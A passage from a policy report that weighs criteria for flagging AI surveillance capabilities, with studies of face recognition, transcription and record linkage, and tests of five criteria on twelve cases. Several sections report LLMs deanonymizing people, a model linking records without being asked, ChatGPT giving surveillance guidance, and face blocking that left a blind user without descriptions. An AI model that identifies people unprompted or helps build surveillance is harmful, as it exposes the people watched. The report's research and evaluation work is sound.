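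In a simple version, let S(*r*) = *r* and G(*p*) = *p*, and let the costs of effort be *ar*²/2 for the government and *bp*²/2 for the opposition, where lower *a* and *b* mean better technology. When each side makes its best choice, *r* = 1/(1 + *ab*) and *p* = *a*/(1 + *ab*).

| Technology | *a* | *b* | Chance that the opposition is stifled | Chance that it wins if not stifled | Chance that the government falls |
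|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor for both | 4 | 4 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| Better for both | 2 | 2 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Better still for both | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| As in the second row, but better for the government only | 1 | 2 | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| As in the second row, but better for the opposition only | 2 | 1 | 33% | 67% | 44% |

As technology keeps improving for both sides, the chance that the government falls first rises and then declines. But prevention increases in every case, even when only the opposition's technology improves, because the government responds to the greater threat. Dragu and Lupu prove that this result holds generally under their assumptions. They also point out that protests become a misleading guide to repression. A study of only the opposition groups that managed to organise will miss those that the government stifled early, and a fall in the number of protesters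 shot may simply mean fewer protests.

Dragu and Lupu cite face recognition as a tool that may help only the government. If so, the fourth row applies, and better technology makes the government safer. The volunteers who identified officers from a video show that the opposition can sometimes gain too, but probably much less.

Dragu and Lupu's model depends heavily on its assumptions. It has one government, one opposition group and two possible outcomes, with no courts, elections or officials who might refuse orders. Most importantly, the opposition in the model always becomes less active when it expects more repression. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* uses a model in which surveillance also changes what citizens can infer about the government, and gets a different result. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which can create a climate of fear.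 But if they also have access to public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and lead to more dissent. Mathematics alone therefore can't settle whether surveillance weakens opposition, although Dragu and Lupu do show that giving protesters better technology needn't make a ruler less secure.

### Evidence from democracies

Research on democracies mostly measures crime, arrests and people's willingness to speak, and much less often who holds power. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, combined 76 evaluations of ordinary security cameras. Crime fell by about 13% compared with similar areas without cameras. The largest reductions were in car parks, and the cameras had no clear effect on violent crime.

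*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. It found that violent crime and homicide fell after police adopted face recognition, and that the racial gap in arrests for violence did not widen. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), had linked the technology to wider gaps between Black and white arrest rates. Cities chose whether and when to adopt face recognition, so other changes in policing could explain part of either result.

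A fall in homicides doesn't concentrate power, but it matters in judging whether the criterion is too broad, because marking all police face recognition might mean losing a real benefit. The racial gap in arrests is a serious harm of a different kind, since unequal arrests can be unjust without making a government harder to remove.

Chilling effects, in which people avoid lawful activities because someone may be watching, are closer to the question of power. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. In an experiment with 255 people, Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, reminded some participants that the government might be monitoring them online. Among those reminded, people who considered surveillance justified became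 less willing to voice opinions they thought were unpopular.

Both studies suggest that surveillance can discourage people even in a democracy with independent courts. But reading less about terrorism is very different from abandoning an opposition party, and neither study involved face recognition. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, shortly after a reminder. Over time, people might grow used to surveillance, or they might become more cautious once they knew someone it had harmed.

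Some systems have been too unreliable to give police much control over anyone. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed trials of live face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. The force's recent figures are far better, so that result is now a poor guide to what the technology can do. It is still a reason to be cautious about export data, since a government that bought a system in 2018 may have gained very little from it.

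Official records can also understate how much a system is used. In 2023 *Politico* reported that New Orleans police had made only 15 face-recognition searches in most of a year, nine of which found no match. Two years later *The Washington Post* reported that a private camera network had meanwhile been sending officers live alerts, so the count of official searches missed most of the surveillance.

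### What each study can rule out

No study separates all three explanations, but each makes some combinations harder to believe.

| Study | Do the tools cause control? | Do controlling regimes buy them? | Do institutions decide the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues on unrest in China | Probably, to a moderate degree | Yes, after unrest | Can't compare political systems |
| Beraja and colleagues on exports | Can't tell | Yes, especially from China | Fits the data, but weakly tested |
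| Xu | Probably | Unlikely to explain the whole effect | Can't compare political systems |
| Dragu and Lupu | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Assumes a ruler who wants control | Leaves institutions out |

In the two Chinese studies, local governments that bought surveillance technology also changed whom they hired and arrested, and the software seems to have weakened later surges of unrest. This is evidence that the technology is not only for show. The export study is evidence that not every government responds to unrest by buying surveillance technology, but it doesn't rule out that something else caused both the purchases and the decline in elections.

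The institutional explanation has the least direct evidence, although much of the use-and-access view relies on it. A good test would compare countries with strong and weak courts that acquired similar systems for reasons unrelated to politics, and would track arrests, protests and elections for several years afterward. The export study comes closest, but it can't show that the systems were similar or that governments used them for the same purpose.

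The most plausible reading is that all three explanations are partly true. Rulers who already control the police buy these tools when they feel threatened, and the tools then help them somewhat. This is a good reason for a criterion to flag police face recognition in a country like China, but a much weaker reason to flag the same software everywhere. Even in China, the size of the effect is too uncertain to show that technology is the main thing keeping the government in power.

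### Speech, gait and linkage

Very little of this evidence concerns the other capabilities. The best evidence on record linkage comes from the Golden Shield's first phase, but that phase also included identity checks and internet monitoring, so we can't tell from Xu's results how much the linked databases contributed. The results are consistent with Sania and colleagues' conclusion that repression doesn't require advanced AI, since the first phase was complete in many places by 2005.

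None of these studies measures the effect of speech transcription or gait recognition separately. Gait recognition identifies people, as face recognition does, so its effects may be similar in kind, but it makes far more mistakes. Transcription could matter more than either if Xu is right that a ruler's main problem is not knowing who is truly opposed, because a transcript may show what two people were planning when a camera shows only that they met. This is an inference from the theory, and the size of the effect would depend on how freely people still spoke once they suspected that software was transcribing them.

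## Whether general-purpose models remove the line between surveillance tools and ordinary skills

The studies of China concern systems that police bought from specialist companies. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, could do some of the same work without a specialist. Suppose an officer has 300 recorded calls, a box of scanned letters, photographs of a meeting and a hotel's guest list. Ten years ago he would have needed separate software for speech, handwriting and images, and a programmer to connect it all. Now he only has to write instructions for one model, sometimes combined with a few others, to transcribe the calls, read the letters, describe the photographs, extract the names and compare them with the guest list.

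This affects every candidate criterion:

- The labour-replacement criterion, already too broad for transcription, would now mark the whole model.
- The marginal-benefit criterion needs separate improvements to judge, but a better general-purpose model improves at many tasks at once.
- The identification-and-linkage criterion looks for an assembled system, which may now consist of a folder of files and a page of instructions. Export rules on "specially designed" products wouldn't cover the model.
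- The use-and-access criterion still applies, but a ministry with a downloaded model may no longer need even a contractor.
- The symmetry criterion depends even more on who holds the files, because both sides can use the same model for every task.

How much this matters depends on how well the models do the work.

### Guessing personal details from ordinary text

A person who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" has probably revealed that they live in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether language models could infer personal details from such clues. They took 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and worked out what they could about each author's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They gave the comments to nine models and compared the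 answers.

GPT-4, the best of the nine models, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, and 95.2% of the time when allowed three guesses. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The human labellers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, while the models saw only the comments. Labelling took the researchers about 112 hours. They estimate that a model is 240 times as fast, which would cut this to about 28 minutes, at a hundredth of the cost.

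These scores measure agreement with the labellers, who could have been wrong. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and even there they found only about two reliable labels per profile. If GPT-4's errors were independent, it would get sex, location and age all correct for about 66% of people whose comments revealed all three.

After a commercial tool deleted every place name it could find, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

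### Finding the person behind an account

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could work out people's names from details that don't identify them on their own, such as being a nurse in Melbourne. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent, a model that can search the web and decide what to do next. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and declined to answer in most of the remaining cases. At $1 to $4 per profile, a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million.

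In a second experiment, the researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those matching 987 LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 99% of its answers were correct, their method found 45.1% of the matching accounts. An older statistical method, designed for film ratings, found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts in public are probably easier to identify than people trying to hide. They argue that the share of wrong answers should change less in harder cases than the share of people found. From another test, on Reddit accounts, they estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of the method would find 9% of the matches, and 90% of its answers would be correct.

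That last estimate is very uncertain. Among 10 million accounts, 1,000 would have a match and the method would find 90 of them. For 90% of its answers to be correct, it could make only about 10 false matches, or one per million accounts. But the test included only 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the method made no false matches among them, its true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000. At that rate it would make about 6,000 false matches alongside the 90 correct ones, so nearly all its matches could be wrong, as with the station camera.

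### Later tests on interviews

Several groups have tried to identify people from 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, which Anthropic published with names removed. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of the scientists interviewed and judged that it had correctly named nine. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports that an earlier method, run on all 1,250 interviews, produced verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group in 53 cases. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the correct names, so the researchers had to judge each match themselves.

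To get around this, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews using details about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. They asked 15 configurations of recent models to identify each person. The best five succeeded 47% to 48% of the time. Two of the five were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three open-weight models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, from what they had learned in training.

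The gap between 3.4% in the real interviews and 48% in the artificial ones matters when estimating the danger to ordinary people. Everyone in the artificial interviews had a public web presence, and the models knew they were looking for such a person. Most people in the real interviews probably said too little, or had too little about them online, to be identified. Those who were identified still lost privacy, but 3.4% is far from population-wide identification.

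For some models, high confidence is also a good sign that an answer is correct. Six of the configurations with web search were correct in 89% to 97% of the cases where they reported high confidence. An agency could therefore ignore the other answers and avoid much of the checking that a less reliable system needs.

### Record linkage without a specialist

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, provide the most direct evidence that instructions can replace a specialist's program. They gave models a few of one person's film ratings, with some dates and scores altered, and asked them to find that person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix customers. The models could write and run code, but received only general instructions in plain language.

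Given two ratings, GPT-5 identified the right customer 79% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 4.5 and 56% to 60% for an algorithm designed for the task. Given eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time. The models' main advantage over the older algorithm is therefore convenience, though a model that weighs clues well can also be more accurate when there are few of them.

Models sometimes link records even when nobody asks them to. In another test, Ko and colleagues gave each model two small tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person appearing in both. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still identified the person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An analyst could learn someone's identity this way without meaning to.

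### Requests that look like routine engineering

An officer who lacks a specialist may also want advice on how to build a system. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, sent ChatGPT 55 plain-language requests for help with surveillance and related tasks. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 (60%). It answered all four requests that combined several kinds of surveillance and six of seven about physical infrastructure such as camera networks, but only two of seven about automated monitoring. It also answered four of the eleven requests about disinformation and censorship. Excluding those eleven, it answered 29 of 44 (66%).

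Hussain's explanation is that many such requests look like routine engineering. Someone who asks how to run face recognition on 500 camera feeds may work for an airport or an interior ministry, and the technical answer is the same. This can't explain every case, since ChatGPT also gave guidance on a covert listening system for a flat. Hussain accepts that much of the information is already available in manuals and forums. The added danger is that a model can collect the scattered pieces, adapt them to one user's situation and answer follow-up questions.

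The 60% figure applies to little beyond this set of requests. Hussain developed them by trial and error, tested one product between March and May 2026, and could not determine which version of the model was answering. One person judged the answers. Each request asked for only a single paragraph or a piece of code, far less than a working camera network requires, and the study didn't compare ChatGPT's help with what a web search would provide.

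In at least one documented case, people used a general-purpose model to work on a surveillance tool. Hussain cites a February 2025 report in which OpenAI said it had banned accounts it linked to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could see these requests because ChatGPT ran on its computers, not on the users' own, as a downloaded model could have.

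### When OpenAI hid faces from its model

Developers can try to withhold a skill, and OpenAI's first widely released model that could interpret images is a good example of the drawbacks. In March 2023, six months before publishing its *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023), OpenAI began working with Be My Eyes, whose app for blind people let users photograph something and hear a description of it. OpenAI reports that the test group grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000 by September, and that the group requested about 25,000 descriptions a day.

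Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reports that an app stopped describing faces to Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in New Zealand who was testing it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, OpenAI was masking faces before the model processed the pictures. This prevented the model from naming anyone, but also from telling Mosen whether somebody was smiling. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reports that OpenAI was concerned about identification and was also unsure whether the model might make inappropriate comments about a person's gender or emotions.

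Be My Eyes wanted to restore descriptions of faces, and warned in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* that its app might meanwhile refuse some pictures altogether. David Redmond later wrote on the website of the charity Vision Ireland that the app was "back to its former glory". He compared the dispute to the rule that taxi drivers must accept guide dogs, and said society hadn't yet decided whether a blind person's right to a description should similarly outweigh a stranger's objection to face analysis.

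A narrower restriction that lets the model describe a face but not name the person preserves much more of the useful skill, though it can still frustrate people with harmless questions. In *Person identification evaluations*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the model wouldn't name public figures who had been dead for years, and another replied that refusing to identify anybody was the simplest safe rule.

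Developers have extended this caution to other media, though unevenly. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* included speaker identification among the risks evaluated, and Anthropic's 2025 documentation said that Claude would refuse to name people in images. But identification from text seems to face weaker limits. When Wen and Li directly asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, to identify the people in their artificial interviews, it correctly named 48% of them.

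### Refusing, removing and never training

A developer can withhold a skill in three ways. The developer can teach or instruct the model to refuse, alter a trained model so that it performs the task badly, or leave the necessary material out of the training data.

Refusal is the easiest option, but it can affect legitimate work. Ko and colleagues repeated their test with the two small tables after instructing the models to protect privacy. The table below gives the results before and after the instruction. The task score measures how well the model did the work the user asked for.

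| Model and request | Identified the person | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary analysis | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| GPT-5, search for a named customer | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5, ordinary analysis | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Claude 4.5, search for a named customer | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

GPT-5 could avoid identifying people with a modest loss of usefulness, while Claude 4.5 became much less useful when the request named a customer. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a fraud investigator sometimes needs to know whether two records belong to the same person.

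A model that refuses to identify someone may also still have the skill to do so. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6% on a sample of interviews that at least one model had previously solved. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found the name in its search results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never named the right person under this instruction, yet it retrieved the name in 62% of cases, so someone who could read the search records would have had the answer. A ministry running an open-weight model could leave the instruction out.

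Developers can try to prevent this by removing knowledge from a finished model, but further training can often restore it. Leaving the material out of the training data seems to work better, though the most relevant evidence concerns biology, not surveillance. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. However, they could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

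This suggests that if a developer left names out of a model's training pictures, the model could still describe a face but couldn't recognise a politician from its training alone. But a ministry doesn't need the model to do that, because it can use ordinary face-recognition software to compare its own photographs.

Withholding the ability to identify people from text would be much harder. Lermen and colleagues' method summarises posts, searches for similar profiles and compares the best candidates. These steps look harmless, and the researchers doubt that AI companies could reliably detect them. A developer could filter out facts about particular people, which would probably reduce the 15% to 28% of people that some models identified without a search, but the model could still look up those facts on the web or in a register. To prevent that, the developer would have to make the model worse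 at reading and comparing documents, which are ordinary skills that a criterion is supposed to spare.

### Records, cameras and legal powers

The main counterargument is that records, cameras and legal powers are still harder to obtain than software. A model that can check a name against a guest list still can't make the hotel hand over the list. In 2023 GPT-4 could recognise a celebrity because it had been trained on many pictures of them, but not an ordinary person, because it had no database like Clearview AI's to search.

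Wen and Li's results support this reply, since finding the right material was a much bigger obstacle than interpreting it. Even in the best configuration, the person's name appeared in the search results for only 53.3% of interviews. Once it appeared, the models identified the person 91.2% of the time.

The same result is less reassuring when a government already has the material. If a register always included the right name among the candidates and the models still chose correctly 91% of the time, accuracy would nearly double from 48%. A real register would also contain many similar people, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Controls on access to records would still protect people, but a general-purpose model would make each failure of those controls more damaging.

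The reply is much weaker for public posts, because people can already copy them. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how quickly users can download posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make future collection harder, but they can't remove copies that people have already made.

General-purpose models also weaken the earlier argument that assembling a surveillance system is hard to hide. If a model writes the code that joins two databases, a ministry may not need the outside programmers whose contracts, complaints or leaks could have revealed the project. Hussain thinks a skilled surveillance engineer would gain little from such help, but a state with limited technical capacity could gain a lot. The biggest beneficiary may therefore be a government that already holds detailed records on its population but has too few engineers to search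 and combine them.

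## Five criteria tried on twelve cases

A useful criterion would cover a ministry that searches everyone's records but not a hospital that runs the same software. Applying the five criteria to the same twelve cases gives a rough idea of how often each one classifies such uses correctly.

The trial compares each criterion's verdicts with assumed answers. A criterion should flag three cases: transcribing every call on a national network, watchlist alerts at a demonstration, and linking tax, travel and location records into files on all residents. It should not flag six others: live captions, doctors' dictation, unlocking a phone by face, gait analysis after a stroke, linking hospital and death records for research, and a newsroom matching officials to company registers. People can reasonably disagree about speech recognition for a minority language, finding a missing child in station footage,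 and gait identification from distant cameras, so those three don't count for or against a criterion at first. The assumed answers and the verdicts are this report's analysis, not findings from the literature.

A few details affect the verdicts and need fixing in advance:

- An interior ministry runs both the call system and the resident files. It ties every transcript to a subscriber, keeps everything, and needs nobody's approval for a search.
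- At the demonstration, police use a watchlist that they compiled under their own policy, without a court order. They delete the faces that don't match.
- Police search the station footage for one named child.
- The distant-gait system records each sighting under the walker's name, but nobody has yet said who will run it.
- An independent committee approved the hospital study, and the researchers receive the linked file without names.

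Two of the cases that should be marked have close counterparts in practice. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it had defined as suspects, and that with cloud storage it began keeping the calls of millions. The article describes stored audio, while the case here adds automatic transcripts of every call. For the case about demonstrations, The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned faces on the approaches to an anti-immigration march in May 2026. The force said it had intelligence about a threat from someone attending and had kept the cameras off the route itself.

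### The verdicts

| Case | Assumed answer | Labour replacement | Marginal benefit | Identification and linkage | Use and access | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live captions | Spare | Mark | Spare | Spare | Spare | Spare |
| Doctors' dictation | Spare | Mark | Spare | Spare | Spare | Spare |
| Every call on a national network | Mark | Mark | Spare | Mark | Mark | Mark |
| Minority-language speech recognition | Disputed | Mark | Spare | Spare | No verdict | No verdict |
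| Unlocking a phone by face | Spare | Mark | Spare | Spare | Spare | Spare |
| Missing child in station footage | Disputed | Mark | Mark | Spare | Spare | Mark |
| Watchlist at a demonstration | Mark | Mark | Mark | Spare | Mark | Mark |
| Gait analysis after a stroke | Spare | Spare | Spare | Spare | Spare | Spare |
| Gait identification from distant cameras | Disputed | Mark | Mark | Mark | No verdict | Mark |
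| Hospital and death records | Spare | Mark | Spare | Mark | Spare | Mark |
| Files on all residents | Mark | Mark | Spare | Mark | Mark | Mark |
| Newsroom and company registers | Spare | Mark | Spare | Spare | Spare | Spare |

Leaving out the disputed cases gives these totals:

| Criterion | Correct marks (of 3) | Wrong marks (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour replacement | 3 | 5 |
| Marginal benefit | 1 | 0 |
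| Identification and linkage | 2 | 1 |
| Use and access | 3 | 0 |
| Symmetry | 3 | 1 |

The labour-replacement criterion excludes only the stroke clinic. Estimating the positions of a patient's joints replaces the work of a laboratory technician, but not of someone who recognises people. The case is borderline because pose-based gait recognition also begins by estimating joint positions.

The marginal-benefit criterion misses the national call system because the next improvement in transcription would probably help viewers and doctors more than the ministry. It also misses the resident files, because the ministry doesn't need better linkage software if every record already carries the same identity number. The criterion does flag the demonstration, since better matching of people who aren't posing for a camera mostly helps someone watch them without their consent. The Straits Times reports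 that London's watchlists come mainly from custody photographs and that CCTV images aren't accurate enough to use. A model that could use those images would let the police list people they had never arrested.

In the marginal-benefit criterion, "watching" has to mean following particular people. Otherwise the criterion would also flag the hospital study, since patients in a national register often haven't agreed to the linkage either.

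The most surprising result is probably that the identification and linkage criterion does not mark the demonstration. Because the police delete the faces that don't match, almost nobody in the crowd enters a lasting record. London's watchlist also covers only about 17,000 people, according to The Straits Times, or around 0.2% of the city's population. The criterion does not take into account why the crowd gathered. If the police searched a national register instead of a watchlist and kept every sighting, the verdict would change to "mark".

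The hospital study also meets this criterion, though only just. To join the files, a linking office has to match deaths to patients across the whole population, and the patients take no part. The office removes the names before researchers see the file, but it could usually put them back.

The symmetry verdicts take into account the data each side already holds. A patient can record and transcribe a consultation as easily as the doctor can, but a citizen can't access the ministry's calls. The hospital study gets a mark because a health service has millions of files to link and a patient has none, even though the researchers aren't watching anyone in particular. A funder who knew only the capability, and not who held the data, would get worse results. The criterion would then give no verdict on transcription and would mark all face matching and all record linkage, for two correct marks and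 three wrong ones.

The use and access criterion classifies every settled case correctly, but this is weak evidence in its favour. The assumed answers already depend on who is doing what to whom, through details such as "a newsroom" or "for research", so a criterion based on those facts is bound to agree with them. It also can't classify a minority-language model before it has users, which is when a research funder would need an answer.

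### Why a test of skills alone can't work

Live captions and national call monitoring can run on the same transcription model. If a criterion looks only at the skill, it has to give both cases the same verdict, because it has no information that could separate them. In symbols, let s(c) be the skill that case c uses, and let f be any rule that assigns a verdict to a skill. Then

s(captions) = s(national calls), so f(s(captions)) = f(s(national calls)).

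One of the two verdicts must be wrong, however carefully somebody words the rule. The same problem arises for the other skills:

| Skill | Case to mark | Cases to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | National calls | Captions, dictation |
| Face matching | Demonstration | Phone unlocking |
| Record linkage | Resident files | Hospital study, newsroom |

A rule that marks only face matching makes one correct mark and one wrong one. Adding either transcription or linkage gives two correct and three wrong. Marking all three skills catches all three cases that should be marked but makes five wrong marks. The labour-replacement criterion also makes five, and rewording it wouldn't help, because no rule about these skills could catch all three cases with fewer wrong marks.

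A funder might still accept some wrong marks. Suppose missing a surveillance case is *w* times as bad as wrongly marking a harmless one. Marking a skill is then worthwhile if *w* exceeds the number of harmless cases that share it, which is one for face matching and two for transcription or linkage. Those numbers depend on which cases were chosen. Transcription has an enormous number of harmless uses in practice, but a national wiretap could also be thousands of times worse than a delay to better captions.

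Cybersecurity has a similar problem. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) finds that offensive and defensive AI capabilities overlap heavily. An AI system that attacks a network to find its weak points helps the owner repair them and an intruder exploit them. The paper's response is differential access, which means giving defenders better access to a capability than attackers have. This requires judging who would use a capability as well as what it can do.

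### Four ways out, and what they cost

A criterion can distinguish captioning from transcribing a country's phone calls if it is applied to something more specific than "transcription". There are four obvious candidates for that narrower subject, and most of them make early judgement harder.

| What to judge | What separates the two cases | When someone can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| A finer skill | Lecture recordings or telephone speech | When researchers choose their data and tests |
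| The next improvement | Who gains most from it | Before funding, but only from a forecast |
| The system | Whether it stores transcripts under subscribers' names | At design or purchase |
| The use | Who listens to whom, and who can stop it | Once there is an operator, often after deployment |

Defining skills more finely causes the least delay, but it works only if it is hard to get from the harmless skill to the dangerous one. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) uses that difficulty as a threshold in its definition of AI weaponisation. The definition covers a system if marginal changes would predictably enable serious misuse, so it excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets.

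Applied to surveillance, this threshold would exempt only the stroke clinic among the settled cases, as the labour-replacement criterion does. The clinic's software would need a newly trained network to recognise people by their walk. The other systems need much less. A caption model needs at most a few hours of telephone recordings before it can transcribe calls, a face-verification model needs only a gallery to identify people, and linkage software needs only different files.

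A funder can also judge the next improvement early, but has to guess who will benefit. A forecast that looks right for a single grant can be wrong for ten grants together.

A system can't be judged until somebody designs or orders it. A licensing office can wait until then and still decide before the system runs, but a research funder usually can't wait that long.

Judging uses takes longest. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the EU's ban on live face identification applies only to using such a system. Other prohibitions in the same law can also cover putting a product on the market. The ban therefore doesn't stop a company from selling a system whose main use would be illegal for most police forces. Discovering a use can take even longer, as it did with the phone calls in Microsoft's data centres.

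### Changing a label and a condition

The totals depend on answers that someone could reasonably change. For example, sparing the missing-child case has good support even among critics of face recognition. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that 12 digital rights groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, would prohibit most live face recognition but allow targeted searches for missing people.

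If a court has approved the watchlist for the demonstration, only the use-and-access verdict changes, from "mark" to "spare". The new verdict is correct only if the order also makes the use acceptable. In the table, "3/3, 5/6" means three correct marks out of three and five wrong marks out of six.

| Criterion | Original answers | Missing child should be spared | Court order, demonstration should still be marked | Court order, demonstration should be spared |
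|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour replacement | 3/3, 5/6 | 3/3, 6/7 | 3/3, 5/6 | 2/2, 6/7 |
| Marginal benefit | 1/3, 0/6 | 1/3, 1/7 | 1/3, 0/6 | 0/2, 1/7 |
| Identification and linkage | 2/3, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/7 | 2/3, 1/6 | 2/2, 1/7 |
| Use and access | 3/3, 0/6 | 3/3, 0/7 | 2/3, 0/6 | 2/2, 0/7 |
| Symmetry | 3/3, 1/6 | 3/3, 2/7 | 3/3, 1/6 | 2/2, 2/7 |

The labour replacement criterion remains far too broad in every column. The order of the other criteria depends on how two cases are judged. If the court order makes the demonstration case acceptable, the identification and linkage criterion has no misses left. The use and access criterion loses its perfect score if the court order doesn't make that case acceptable, or if the search for the child should be marked after all.

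The 12 groups would probably keep the mark on the demonstration. They want a judge or another independent authority to approve each deployment, but also want no live face recognition at protests. These demands are consistent, because someone who stays home for fear of the cameras may not know or care that a judge approved the list.

London's rules require no court order. According to the High Court of Justice's summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), officers must assess whether each deployment is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from lawful protest. The court upheld the policy in April 2026. But the claimants hadn't challenged its proportionality, so the judgment doesn't settle whether scanning people on their way to a particular march is justified.

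A court order also protects people only as well as the law the court applies. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* describes government plans to use live face recognition for general immigration enforcement. Watchlists could then include people who had overstayed a visa, which the article describes as a civil matter, not a crime. A judge could properly approve such a list, even though it would be much longer.

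Real deployments also mix cases that the table separates. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* reports that cameras at Manchester's Caribbean Carnival in August 2026 produced 34 alerts, which led to 11 arrests. The system also identified a missing child. Judging that system as a whole would have meant accepting or rejecting both uses together. The station case is easier to separate because the police are searching recorded footage for one face.

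### The criteria against the four demands

| Criterion | Marks population-wide surveillance | Spares ordinary skills | Works before deployment | Survives recombination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour replacement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by marking nearly every part |
| Marginal benefit | Rarely | Yes | Yes, from a forecast | No |
| Identification and linkage | Mostly | Mostly | At design or purchase | If an outsider can see the assembly |
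| Use and access | Yes | Yes | Only through conditions on access | Yes, if someone discovers the use |
| Symmetry | If the data holder is known | Mostly | If the data holder is known | Only if someone checks again when the data change hands |

None of the five criteria meets all four demands. The demands for accuracy and for an early verdict conflict, because most of the facts that distinguish a hospital from a ministry don't exist yet when a funder chooses between research proposals. A funder can establish some of them early by imposing conditions, such as keeping a model on a monitored service, but those conditions must then hold for as long as the model is useful.

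### A score instead of a verdict

Under a yes-or-no verdict, the demonstration and the national call system count as equally bad, which few people would accept. The British government prefers to weigh several factors. Biometric Update reports that, in its response to a consultation, the government said the decision on whether police may use face recognition should take account of the scale and nature of the deployment and its effect on individual rights, as well as the seriousness of the crime.

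A simple version gives each case 0, 1 or 2 points on six features. The scores below are illustrative.

| Feature | National calls | Demonstration | Newsroom | Missing child | Hospital study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers a whole population | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Identifies people who take no part | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Creates lasting linked records | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Operator can punish the people watched | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
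| No independent approval | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Exposes political activity | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

A cut-off at 8 points gives the assumed answer for every settled case in the table. It also separates the demonstration from the search for the child, although both use the same technology and the same police.

But the scores are close. With a court order, the demonstration would drop to 6 points, below the newsroom. If lasting records counted double, the newsroom would have 9 points, and the hospital study would tie with the demonstration at 8. The newsroom scores badly partly because nobody licenses its investigations, but a government that required journalists to obtain a licence would be concentrating power. Adding points lets a high score on one feature make up for a zero on another, even when the zero is the reason the case is harmless.

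One remedy is to require certain features together, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) does for dual-use technology in general. The paper recommends spreading technology that favours defence, and withholding technology that both favours offence and could be catastrophic. Neither recommendation covers the large group of technologies that favour the stronger side without threatening a catastrophe, which probably includes most surveillance tools.

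Another remedy is to sort the results into more than two groups. Forethought published the proposal to limit, permit or encourage AI capabilities, and a funder could use the same three outcomes. It might permit captions, for example, and give a grant to software that helps newsrooms trace officials' business interests.

### A rule in two stages

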